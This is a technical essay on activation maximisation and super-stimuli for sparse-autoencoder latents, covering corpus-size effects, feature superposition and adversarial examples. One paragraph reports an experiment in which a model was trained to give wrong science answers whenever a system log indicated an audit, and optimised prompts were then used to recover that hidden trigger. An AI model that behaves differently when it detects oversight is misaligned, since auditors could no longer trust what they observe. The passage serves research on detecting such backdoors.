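These ratios should be treated with caution, because one of the scores Graham and colleagues report for the corpus examples themselves is impossibly high. An activation on a corpus example divided by the corpus maximum can't exceed 1. The corpus examples averaged 0.85, as expected, but one scored 35.38, so for at least one latent the denominator was far below what the corpus examples reached. Outside the fluency band, a text by GPT-4o also scored 31.64, which is surprising for a method that averaged 0.68. The optimised text that scored 27.5 belongs to a different group of latents from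 the corpus example that scored 35.38, so the same error may not affect it, but the published summaries don't show whether it does.

Some of the reported ratios are also negative, although an SAE latent's activation can't be. The program may have measured the latent's values on the new texts before the function that removes negative values, then divided them by maxima that Neuronpedia had measured after that function.

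The win rates don't depend on which number the program divides by. If an optimised text has an activation of 60 and the best corpus example has 40, the optimised text wins whether the program divides both by 40 or by 4, though its ratio changes from 1.5 to 15. The evidence that optimised text usually beats the corpus examples is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does so by a factor of three or four.

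The excess also varied with the kind of latent. Graham and colleagues sorted the latents into 27 groups by how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and how much of a passage they respond to. They reported the best method's average ratio for each group. Among latents that respond to few words, seven of the nine groups had averages between 1.6 and 2.1. Among those that respond to many, the averages ran from 2.3 to 14.0, though the group at 14.0 had only two latents. This pattern makes sense if a large corpus contains a single word in almost every context that matters, but only a small share of the possible combinations of many related words.

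The advantage over the corpus shrank when Graham and colleagues optimised the average activation across the text instead of the peak activation. Standard EPO then exceeded the top corpus examples on 67% of latents, while the GPT-4o variant did so on 58% and the refilling variant on 50%. Neuronpedia had selected those examples for a high peak, and many have a low average, so they should have been easy to exceed.

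In this test, EPO's mean ratio was 17.6 but its median was 4.1, which shows how far a few extreme cases can raise an average. The main test has no published medians, but its typical ratios may also be lower than its averages.

### Where the search falls short of the dataset

Cardoso and colleagues tested the same model and also took their natural examples from Neuronpedia, but their success was much less uniform. They plot the mean ratio for each layer but don't give the values or report what share of the 486 latents had a ratio above 1. Readers can't work out that share from the mean alone. For example, four latents with ratios of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 2.3 have a mean of 1.1, although only one of them has a super-stimulus.

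Their win rates don't show how far the prompts exceeded natural activations either, because they compare optimisers with each other. When ADAPT beat GCG, both prompts may still have been below the dataset maximum. The test of success was also lenient, since a prompt only had to place in the top five among the latent's 15 strongest dataset examples and could do so without reaching the maximum. Even by that standard, GCG failed on a substantial number of latents where ADAPT succeeded.

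To measure how difficult a latent was, they tracked GCG's six prompts through every round of the search:

$$H = \left(\frac{1}{S\,T\,a_{\max}}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(a_{s,t},\,0)\right)^{-1}$$

Here $a_{s,t}$ is the activation of prompt $s$ in round $t$, $S$ is the number of prompts, $T$ is the number of rounds and $a_{\max}$ is the dataset maximum. The hardness $H$ is one divided by the average ratio of activation to dataset maximum over the whole run. It is 2 if the six prompts average half the dataset maximum, and close to 1 if they all reach the maximum almost at once and stay there.

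The harder latents were concentrated in the last three of the six layers tested. For a later experiment, in which people rated how clearly prompts matched their latents, Cardoso and colleagues drew 50 latents from those layers, deliberately favouring hard ones. They then added ten latents with ratios above 1 to get more high-activation prompts.

For some latents, a corpus scan can easily find stronger inputs than an optimiser does. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a rare, narrow latent may respond to only one token in the vocabulary. Until the search tries that token, no swap raises the activation much, so nothing guides the search towards it. A corpus scan will find the token if it appears anywhere in the corpus. If an optimiser doesn't reach the dataset maximum on such a latent, the search has failed, because the dataset contains a stronger input than the one it found.

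It remains puzzling that Graham and colleagues beat the corpus on nearly every latent in the same model. Their latents came from layer 15 and above, where Cardoso and colleagues found the search harder, so the choice of layers should have worked against them. Other differences worked in their favour:

- They counted the highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Cardoso and colleagues counted only the last token.
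- The texts in their benchmark range from 10 to 100 tokens, against about 10 for most of the prompts in the ADAPT tests. A longer text has more room for context that a latent needs.
- Cardoso and colleagues stopped EPO after 50 rounds, the point at which the GPT-4o variant in ContextBench makes its first call to GPT-4o. Thompson and colleagues had run EPO for 300.
- Graham and colleagues chose latents that looked interesting, whereas Cardoso and colleagues sampled at random within groups.

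Nobody has yet varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### How the size of the corpus changes the ratio

Dataset size affects ratios for text, as it did for the goldfish neuron. The researchers who adapted EPO to GPT-2 Small chose a latent that seemed to respond to text about legalising drugs. Their first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any example in their dataset of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens. Thompson and colleagues used a dataset about 160 times larger for Pythia-12B.

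A rare latent, active on one token in a million, would be active about three times in the smaller corpus and about 500 times in the larger one. The strongest of 500 activations will usually be higher than the strongest of three.

The near-logarithmic growth that Xiao and Kreiman found for image units gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that a latent's dataset maximum grows in the same way:

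$$M(N) = M_0 + k\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here $M(N)$ is the maximum activation in a corpus of $N$ tokens, $M_0$ is the maximum in a smaller corpus of $N_0$ tokens, and $k$ is how much the maximum rises with each tenfold increase in corpus size. In an invented example, if $M_0$ is 30 in a corpus of 3 million tokens and $k$ is 4, the maximum in 500 million tokens would be about 38.9. A prompt with an activation of 36 would have a ratio of 1.2 against the smaller corpus but 0.93 against the larger one, so it would no longer be a super-stimulus. A prompt with an activation of 90 would still be a super-stimulus, though its ratio would drop from 3.0 to 2.3.

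Corpus size therefore matters most for ratios near 1. Whether language-model latents follow this curve is an open question. If a latent's strongest trigger is very rare, its highest natural activation might jump when a larger corpus includes that trigger.

The highest natural activation found depends on the variety of the data as well as the amount. Xiao and Kreiman compared two samples with equal numbers of photographs, one drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet categories and the other from ten categories chosen at random. The ten-category sample gave significantly lower maximum activations in CaffeNet's later layers. Similarly, a corpus made up mostly of news articles could give such a low maximum for a latent for computer code that an ordinary line of code would look like a super-stimulus.

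The optimised and natural activations in a ratio must also be measured in the same way. The GPT-2 study later tested latents in Gemma 1 2B, but it reports their activations as raw dot products between the model's internal state and the latent's direction. These omit the SAE's bias and scaling factor, so dividing them by the maxima on Neuronpedia would not give a valid ratio.

The toy latent from the first section, with weights (1, 0.5) and a bias of −1, shows how misleading the result could be. On the state (3, 1), the dot product is 3.5, and adding the bias gives an activation of 2.5. If 2.5 were also the dataset maximum, dividing the dot product by it would give a ratio of 1.4, even though the input activates the latent only as strongly as the strongest natural example.

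## The view that super-stimuli show what a feature represents

The case for treating a super-stimulus as better evidence of a feature's meaning than natural examples depends on how the input was made, not on how high the activation ratio is. An optimised image contains mostly what raised the activation, while a photograph also contains whatever else was in front of the camera.

### Causes and companions

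Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". They illustrate this with four units from one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet. The photographs that most activate one unit show baseballs, but its optimised image suggests it detects stripes. For the other three, the photographs suggest animal faces, clouds and buildings, while the optimised images suggest snouts, fluffiness and sky.

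A toy version shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose a unit's activation is $a = 3s$, where $s$ is the amount of striped texture in an image, and let $b$ measure how much of a ball the image contains. Then

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s} = 3, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial b} = 0$$

In a collection where most striped things are baseballs, the activation rises with $b$ almost as reliably as with $s$, so a reader can't tell from the top photographs which of the two matters. Gradient ascent follows the derivatives, which lead it to add stripes but not a ball.

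This only works if the search can change the stripes without changing the ball, and regularisers limit that freedom. A generator network trained on photographs may put the ball back, because those stripes usually appear with one. Olah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Strong regularisation gives more realistic images but risks bringing back misleading correlations, while weak regularisation avoids the correlations but is "less connected to real use". A fluency penalty probably has a similar effect on text, since the language model that scores the prompt has learned which words usually occur together.

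Cardoso and colleagues make the same case for language models, calling it "causal grounding". They cite evidence that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. An optimised prompt does activate the latent, but even a ten-token prompt has many properties, and a reader still has to guess which of them caused the activation.

Thompson and colleagues narrow that guess by swapping tokens. At each position in an optimised prompt, they try 32 replacements and record the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the smallest drop is substantial, the exact token matters, but if only the largest is, many other tokens would work too. By this test, a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B depended on the last few tokens of its prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

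### Why the top examples from one corpus can mislead

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that an individual BERT neuron's activations on natural examples can seem to encode a single, simple concept when the neuron in fact encodes something far more complex.

One source of the illusion is that common corpora contain only a small part of the range of sentences possible in English. A hypothetical neuron might activate at 9 on song titles, 8 on the dates of battles and 7 on questions about money. Its top examples would be song titles in an encyclopaedia, but questions about money in a collection of questions from a finance website. A label based on either set of examples would fit that corpus but leave out the neuron's other responses.

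The other source of the illusion is the geometry of BERT's internal states. Similar sentences tend to lie close together, so the sentences farthest along a given direction are often neighbours and resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents anything in the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for combinations of neurons. A set of similar top examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature has one meaning.

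A corpus can also lack any text that activates a feature. Thompson and colleagues used optimisation to find that the misspelling "exmaple" activates the Pythia neuron for phrases such as "for example", which they would otherwise have needed a large dataset to discover. They also point out that the text a model receives in use often differs from its training data, sometimes because a user wants to cause trouble. But the compute needed for optimisation grows with the number of features, while one scan of a corpus serves thousands of them, so optimisation takes less compute only for a few features at a time.

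An optimiser isn't confined to one corpus, but it usually returns only one kind of extreme input, so it can miss other patterns that activate the same neuron. For the invented neuron, it would probably return song titles and nothing about battles or money. Thompson and colleagues cite the BERT study both to argue for searching beyond the dataset and to warn that the highest-activating prompts may not represent a feature's typical behaviour.

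Olah and colleagues deal with this by optimising several images together and adding a term that rewards differences between them:

$$C = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \neq p} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_q)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_q)\|}$$

Here $G_p$ is a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places in image $p$. It roughly summarises the image's textures, and $\mathrm{vec}$ turns it into a list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, so $C$ is higher when the images have different textures.

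For one unit, a single optimised image would have been misleading, because it showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the extra term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit mostly detects fur texture. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. However, the extra term can also introduce irrelevant details, because it pushes the images to differ. For another unit, it produced images of cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that the unit has no single meaning.

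### Labels that optimised text corrected

In language models, the evidence for this view comes mostly from individual latents whose labels changed after someone read the optimised text, including the two ContextBench latents from the first section.

For the latent that is active mostly on the number "1", Graham and colleagues found that Neuronpedia's description also misled GPT-4o, which wrote text that failed to target the latent. EPO, which didn't use the description, produced specific inputs that activated the latent strongly. But the error was in the description, and a person might have noticed it without an optimiser by checking which tokens in the corpus the latent was active on.

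The celebrity latent is a better case for optimisation, because its corpus examples were misleading. The optimised text about famous people of the past widens the label from "recent celebrities" to something like "famous people" without overturning it. This also fits the argument about companions, because most mentions of famous people in web text are probably of recent ones, which makes fame and recency hard to separate.

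The researchers who adapted EPO to Gemma 1 2B report a larger revision. They had labelled one latent "something is prohibited" after a quick look at the top examples and Neuronpedia's explanation. The optimised prompts were more about meetings, and they decided that their first reading was probably wrong. The case shows that optimised prompts can correct a hasty reading, which is easier than correcting a careful one. The new label is also only an impression. A better test of which label is right would be to measure the latent's activation on ordinary sentences that mention a meeting but no prohibition, and on others that mention a prohibition but no meeting.

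Optimised text doesn't always suggest a label for a feature. Thompson and colleagues found several kinds of prompt for a neuron in layer 3 of Pythia-12B: some had words for components, such as "nodal" and "modules", some had numbered list items, and some had the word "depending". They could not work out what the neuron does. Cardoso and colleagues are more confident about SAE latents. They conclude that optimisation recovers "meaningful feature patterns rather than exploiting artifacts", based partly on human raters finding high-activation prompts easier to interpret.

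### Supposed reasoning features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one popular kind of label based on natural text describes something that occurs alongside a feature's real trigger instead of the trigger itself. Several research groups had identified "reasoning features" by looking for latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But reasoning text also contains more words such as "wait" and "let", so a latent for one of those words would pass the same test.

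Ma and colleagues first repeated the usual selection. They compared each latent's activation on reasoning text and on ordinary web text using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

They kept the 100 latents with the highest $d$ in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. For example, one method added three tokens, and another added a single three-token phrase.

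In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active, counting effects as small as $d = 0.2$. Across the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of candidates showed large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8. Ma and colleagues classified each latent by its strongest result from several insertion methods, which makes the percentages somewhat higher than any one method would give. Even so, the average effect of the insertions ranged from 0.52 to 1.47, similar to the 0.68 to 1.04 by which the candidates had separated reasoning from ordinary text in the main combinations. Inserting a few words therefore produced much of the difference that had been used to label these latents.

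For up to 20 of the remaining latents in each combination, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the latent might detect and wrote counterexamples. Some counterexamples were texts without reasoning that had to reach at least half of the latent's highest activation on the reasoning samples. Others were paraphrases of reasoning that had to keep the meaning but bring the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents tested this way counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or on the formal phrasing of a textbook problem.

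The test was strict because a latent that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also have counterexamples. Gemini made the final classification. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might spread reasoning over many latents, or that a latent might mix cue words with some aspect of reasoning.

The inserted tokens came from a ranking of corpus text, not from an optimiser, so none of them were super-stimuli. The study therefore gives more support to this view's premise, that labels based on natural text often describe things that occur alongside what the feature represents, than to optimisation as the remedy. Inserting words from the corpus was enough to expose the problem, and it took modest resources.

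### Shortcuts as facts about the feature

An optimiser given one of these latents would probably fill its prompt with cue words such as "wait". Graham and colleagues write that if a latent is strongly active on word patterns instead of the concept in its label, "this reveals a property of the feature itself". A researcher who expected reasoning might call the prompt cheating, but on this argument the label was wrong and should be corrected to describe the cue words.

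Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such latents. They model the internal state during reasoning as a fixed cue plus a part that varies with how the reasoning is written:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other perpendicular directions. If the SAE has a latent for every direction, the penalty on active latents shrinks each component $h_j$ to

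$$z_j = \mathrm{sign}(h_j)\,\max\left(|h_j| - \frac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Take $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 directions for the varying part. The cue has a size of 1 and shrinks to 0.8. The varying part has the same total size on average, but each of its 100 components is typically only about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of them vanish. By Ma and colleagues' bound, less than 6% of the varying part's squared length survives on average, compared with 64% for the cue. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out how an SAE actually trains. But it shows how an SAE could keep the cue and lose most of the reasoning, in which case an optimised prompt full of cue words would be an accurate picture of the latent.

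A different ContextBench task shows a limit of this argument. The task was to edit a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that a language model would be more likely to call the plan "rash". EPO inserted a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made the word more likely in its medical sense. The result shows one way to raise the probability of "rash", but not what would make the model expect experts to find a plan hasty. Graham and colleagues separate informative shortcuts from uninformative artefacts by reading the outputs, with the limit on cross-entropy as a filter, so the distinction depends partly on the reader's judgement.

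### What activates a feature and what the network uses it for

Even a perfect account of what activates a feature may leave out what the network uses it for. Similarly, a list of everything that sets off a smoke alarm could include burnt toast without showing that the alarm is meant to warn of fires. A feature's role depends on what later layers do with its activation, which activation maximisation doesn't measure.

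Some latents are hard to describe without looking at their effects on the model's output. Cardoso and colleagues mention latents that correspond to a prediction, called "Say X" features because they make a particular next word more likely. If a latent raised the probability of "dog" after many different phrases, an optimised prompt might be about kennels, and a reader might label the latent "kennels". Cardoso and colleagues therefore showed their raters the model's three most likely next tokens alongside each prompt.

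Researchers can test a feature's role by changing it inside the model and observing the output. Ma and colleagues tested three of their candidate reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B by adding twice the feature's maximum activation along its decoder direction. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's score stayed at 26.7% for one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% for the others. On a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Strengthening the features did not improve reasoning, but such a large change could damage a model's answers whatever the features do. Ma and colleagues put little weight on the result. They note that steering a feature for the word "wait" could change how a model writes without showing that the feature has any part in reasoning.

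The objection shows that a super-stimulus is not enough to establish a feature's role. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a super-stimulus shows what the feature detects, which is what someone needs to know before using a "reasoning" latent as a monitor. A feature's role can also match what it detects. Graham and colleagues trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log indicated that someone was auditing it. When they used EPO to maximise the probability of wrong answers, it never found prompts that resembled the audit logs. They then fitted a linear probe, a direction that separates text with the trigger from text without it, and used EPO to maximise activation along it. The new prompts were much closer to the real trigger, and they made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

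In that experiment, the optimised input recovered what the direction represented, and the model acted on it. But fitting the probe required labelled examples of the trigger, so Graham and colleagues already knew what the direction represented before they began. Researchers have no such examples for a newly found latent.

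## The view that super-stimuli exploit a feature's geometry

A feature's activation is a single number that sums contributions from everything in the model's internal state. A search that maximises this number can raise it as much through many small overlaps with other features as through the concept itself. On the geometric view, a super-stimulus may therefore contain little of the concept and a lot of interference from other features.

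### Length and direction

Leave out the bias for now. A latent's activation is then the dot product of its encoder weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the state $\mathbf{x}$, which is the product of three factors:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\|\mathbf{w}\|$ and $\|\mathbf{x}\|$ are the lengths of the two lists of numbers, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Let $\mathbf{x}^*$ be the state that the optimised input produces and $\mathbf{x}_{\max}$ the state at the dataset maximum. The weights are the same in both cases, so their length cancels:

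$$\text{activation ratio} = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}^*\|}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\max}\|}\times\frac{\cos\theta^*}{\cos\theta_{\max}}$$

A ratio of 3 could come from a state that points the same way and is three times as long, a state of the same length whose cosine is 0.6 instead of 0.2, or a mixture, such as 1.5 times the length and twice the cosine.

The ratio of lengths has little to do with meaning. Making a state longer raises its dot product with every active latent in the same proportion, so a latent for French text and a latent for legal disclaimers would both go up. Many language models also rescale the state to a standard length before each layer uses it, so a latent computed from the state before rescaling can show an increase that never reaches the next layer.

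The ratio of cosines is more specific, because it depends on how much of the state lies along this latent's direction. A newspaper article about legalising drugs also has a language, a tone and a grammatical structure, which make the state longer and may add nothing to the dot product. If the optimiser leaves these out, the cosine goes up, which fits the view that super-stimuli show what a feature represents. But the cosine also goes up if the optimiser adds many unrelated features that each point slightly in the latent's direction, and we can't tell from the ratio alone which happened.

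A negative bias exaggerates the ratio between two activations. The toy latent from the first section, with weights (1, 0.5) and a bias of −1, has dot products of 3.5 with the state (3, 1) and 35 with (30, 10). The second state points in the same direction and is ten times as long, but adding the bias gives activations of 2.5 and 34, a ratio of 13.6. Anyone who measures an activation ratio already has both states, so they could also report the lengths and cosines.

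### An invented example of interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write out what a feature picks up from the others. Suppose that the state $\mathbf{h}$ is a sum of features, where feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length 1. The dot product of the state with the direction of feature $j$ is

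$$\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference. Most features are absent on natural inputs, so the sum stays small. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can create combinations of features that never occur in natural data. An optimiser can create such combinations too.

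In an invented example, forty features are perpendicular to each other, and each has a cosine of 0.1 with a target feature. The table compares three states:

| State | Length | Cosine with the target | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept alone, at strength 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The forty other features, at strength 5 each | 31.6 | 0.63 | 20 |
| The same forty, scaled down to a total length of 10 | 10 | 0.63 | 6.3 |

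Each of the forty features adds only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, but together they add 20, twice what the concept gives, even though the concept itself is absent. The activation ratio of 2 is the product of a length ratio of 3.16 and a cosine ratio of 0.63, so the whole gain comes from length. If the total length is held at 10, the forty features reach only 6.3, less than the concept alone.

More generally, if $m$ perpendicular features each have a cosine of $\varepsilon$ with the target and equal strengths, a state of total length $L$ gives an activation of

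$$L\,\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$$

At a fixed length, quadrupling the number of features doubles the activation. If each feature has a cosine of 0.1 with the target direction, a hundred of them would reach a combined cosine of 1, and they would then add up to the target direction itself. No combination of other features can therefore produce a higher activation than the pure concept at the same length, but the activation has no upper limit if length is unrestricted.

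However, real texts don't contain a concept in its pure form. Suppose the best natural example also has a length of 10 but a cosine of only 0.4, because most of its state represents other things. Its activation is 4, so the forty features at 6.3 would be a super-stimulus with a ratio of about 1.6, even though the concept is absent and the length is the same. Limiting length therefore restricts interference, but interference could still explain a ratio above 1.

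*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that networks can learn negative biases that cancel small amounts of interference, but that this works only while the total interference stays bounded. With a bias of −1, the target would stay inactive if one or two of the forty features were active, but all forty at once would give it an activation of 19.

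A real search may not be able to do everything that the geometry in the example allows. An optimiser can only change pixels or tokens, not set the state directly, and ten tokens may not be enough to activate forty chosen features at once. A fluency penalty rules out still more combinations. A separate question for image networks is whether optimised images reach the feature through the same processing path as photographs.

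### A control with random directions

A control experiment by Thompson and colleagues comes closest to testing this view on a language model. They used Pythia-12B, whose state at each layer is a list of 5,120 numbers. They picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers, 350 in all, and searched for text that put the model in a state aligned with each one. Like the target in the invented example, a random direction has small overlaps with a great many features, but there is no reason to expect it to represent a concept, as the target does.

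They compared three ways of finding text: 1,024 prompts made of random tokens, a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile, and EPO. Some directions were much easier to line up with than others, so they put all the results on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{\text{alignment} - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the alignment over the random prompts. If those were 2 and 0.5, a text with an alignment of 5 would have a $z$ of 6.

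With no limit on fluency, EPO reached the most extreme alignments of the three methods. It could influence the state at every layer, though less in the middle layers. Thompson and colleagues illustrate how much more efficient this is than random sampling with a value 7.5 standard deviations above the mean, which a normal distribution would produce only once in trillions of draws.

The advantage over the Pile scan disappeared when the prompts had to be fluent, defined here as having a cross-entropy below 6. Prompts with alignment three standard deviations lower were about as fluent as the Pile.

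Thompson and colleagues standardised the state before measuring alignment, but they don't say over what. If they standardised across the 5,120 entries of each state, every state had the same length, and the results reflect direction alone. If they standardised each entry across a dataset, longer states could still have scored higher.

A very high activation is weak evidence that a direction means anything, because an optimiser can also get extreme values from random directions. A garbled prompt that activates a direction more strongly than any example in the dataset is weak evidence for the same reason.

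An advantage that persists under a fluency limit may be better evidence. Optimised prompts for the Pythia neuron that responds to "for example" kept their advantage under such a limit, even though the neuron's natural examples came from five times as many tokens as the random-direction scan covered. The average ratio for ContextBench's latents also barely fell under a fluency limit, but that limit was much looser. A proper test would use the same optimiser, model, corpus and fluency limit for both latents and random directions.

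The rating experiment by Cardoso and colleagues, mentioned earlier, provides some evidence against a purely geometric reading. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). GCG's prompts could be gibberish, but their ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), and those above the dataset maximum were overwhelmingly interpretable. If these prompts had worked mainly by combining unrelated features, they should have received low ratings.

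Cardoso and colleagues suggest that interference between latents matters most at lower activations. However, the raters could see each latent's explanation and top examples, so they might have recognised the right pattern in a prompt that got much of its activation from other tokens.

### Adversarial examples and superposition

Research on adversarial examples tests the same mechanism in networks whose overlaps can be controlled or measured. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Searching for one is like searching for a super-stimulus, except that the search must stay close to the original input.

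*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked superposition to vulnerability to attack in small networks that squeeze many features into few dimensions. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with stronger attacks on 30 models that each compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature appeared in the data, because rarer features lead to more superposition, and vulnerability again rose with superposition.

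They also tested the reverse by training the models on attacked inputs to make them robust. This reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about half that of ordinary models. But vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, which is also a kind of superposition, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis used SAEs to count active latents in a larger network, the image classifier ResNet-18. In the last stage they examined, an ordinary image activated 126 latents on average, while an image altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. A weaker one-step attack barely changed the count. An attack that works through many overlaps should raise the count, though other unusual images might too. Researchers could also count the latents that super-stimuli activate. In the invented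 example, the concept alone involves one feature and the interfering state involves forty.

Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted the attacks themselves. They built a small network that adds up evidence for each of several classes and has to pick the class with the most. A bottleneck forces the classes to share dimensions. If $\mathbf{W}_e$ is the matrix that turns the inputs into the internal state and $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $\mathbf{w}_k$ are the directions of two classes, the most efficient small change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

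$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \propto \mathbf{W}_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)$$

Each input changes in proportion to how far its direction points from class $j$ towards class $k$. Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions, where class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points halfway between (1, 0) and (0, −1) instead, the same attack strongly reduces the evidence for class 3, although the task does not involve that class.

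Attacks found by ordinary gradient search closely matched the prediction. Their average cosine similarity to it was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The arrangement of the classes also explained when an attack on one network would work on another. Networks trained separately on uncorrelated inputs arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over between them. When the data had strong correlations, the networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks carried over.

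They then trained a vision transformer, a more realistic image classifier, to sort pictures into ten classes through a bottleneck. With a 2-dimensional bottleneck, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack would affect the other classes' scores (correlation 0.89). The correlation was only 0.16 with a 10-dimensional bottleneck.

But the wider bottleneck hardly made the classifier more robust. Its accuracy under attack was 13.8% with 10 dimensions and 11.5% with 2. Interference at the last step therefore explained the form of the attacks much better than it explained their success, perhaps because overlaps remained in earlier layers or because the attacks exploited other weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

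Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more awkward result for the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. They measure superposition by running an SAE on a layer and calculating each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation. From the shares they compute an effective number of features, $F$, and divide it by the number of neurons, $N$:

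$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four latents have equal shares of the activation, $F$ is 4, and in a layer of two neurons $\psi$ is 2. If one latent has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the models' weights.

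If superposition caused vulnerability to attacks, training a network to resist them should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depended on the task and the size of the network. In small networks that sorted images into two classes, the training up to doubled the number of effective features. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in late ones. They conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one short of capacity drops some.

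Interference could still be the mechanism. The measure counts the features in use but not the angles between them, so a network could gain features and still arrange them in a way that is harder to exploit. The measure also depends on the quality of the SAE, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparisons, not for absolute counts. But their result means that the amount of superposition in a layer is a poor guide to how easily an optimiser can exploit it.

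These experiments show that a gradient search will use overlaps when a network has many of them, even under a tight limit on how far the input may change. A search for a super-stimulus usually has no such limit, so it can use overlaps more freely. None of the experiments measures how much of a language-model latent's super-stimulus comes from interference.

### Interference as part of what the feature computes

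Someone who thinks super-stimuli show what a feature represents can accept this mechanism and still object to the conclusion. If later layers use a feature's activation, an activation of 20 affects them in the same way whether it comes from forty small overlaps or from the concept. The feature's label may be wrong, as with the supposed reasoning features.

A preliminary test by Stevinson and colleagues gives this some support. They adversarially altered 10,000 images so that a large vision model misclassified every one, then replaced the model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The model still misclassified at least 98% of the images with the replacement at early and middle layers, and 89% at the last layer. The SAE's latents could therefore express most of the changes that misled the model, and the rest of the network acted on them.

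Interference can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and then recover lists of which words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network reconstructs each word by summing the word's own signal and interference from the other words present, then adding a bias and applying a ReLU. If interference were only noise, the network should recover a word best when it appears alone.

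For some words the opposite was true. The network could hardly recover "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but among related words such as the band members' surnames it recovered more than half of the variance. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. "December" also helps the network recover "Christmas". When all twelve months appear together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so a list of months doesn't make the network wrongly reconstruct "Christmas".

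*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a subspace because their relationships matter. It treats this geometry as a core part of how features coexist.

If the forty features in the invented example represented words that often accompany the concept, their overlaps would reflect something the network had learned about the concept. A super-stimulus for "Christmas" full of December, snow and carols would then be informative even if it never mentioned Christmas.

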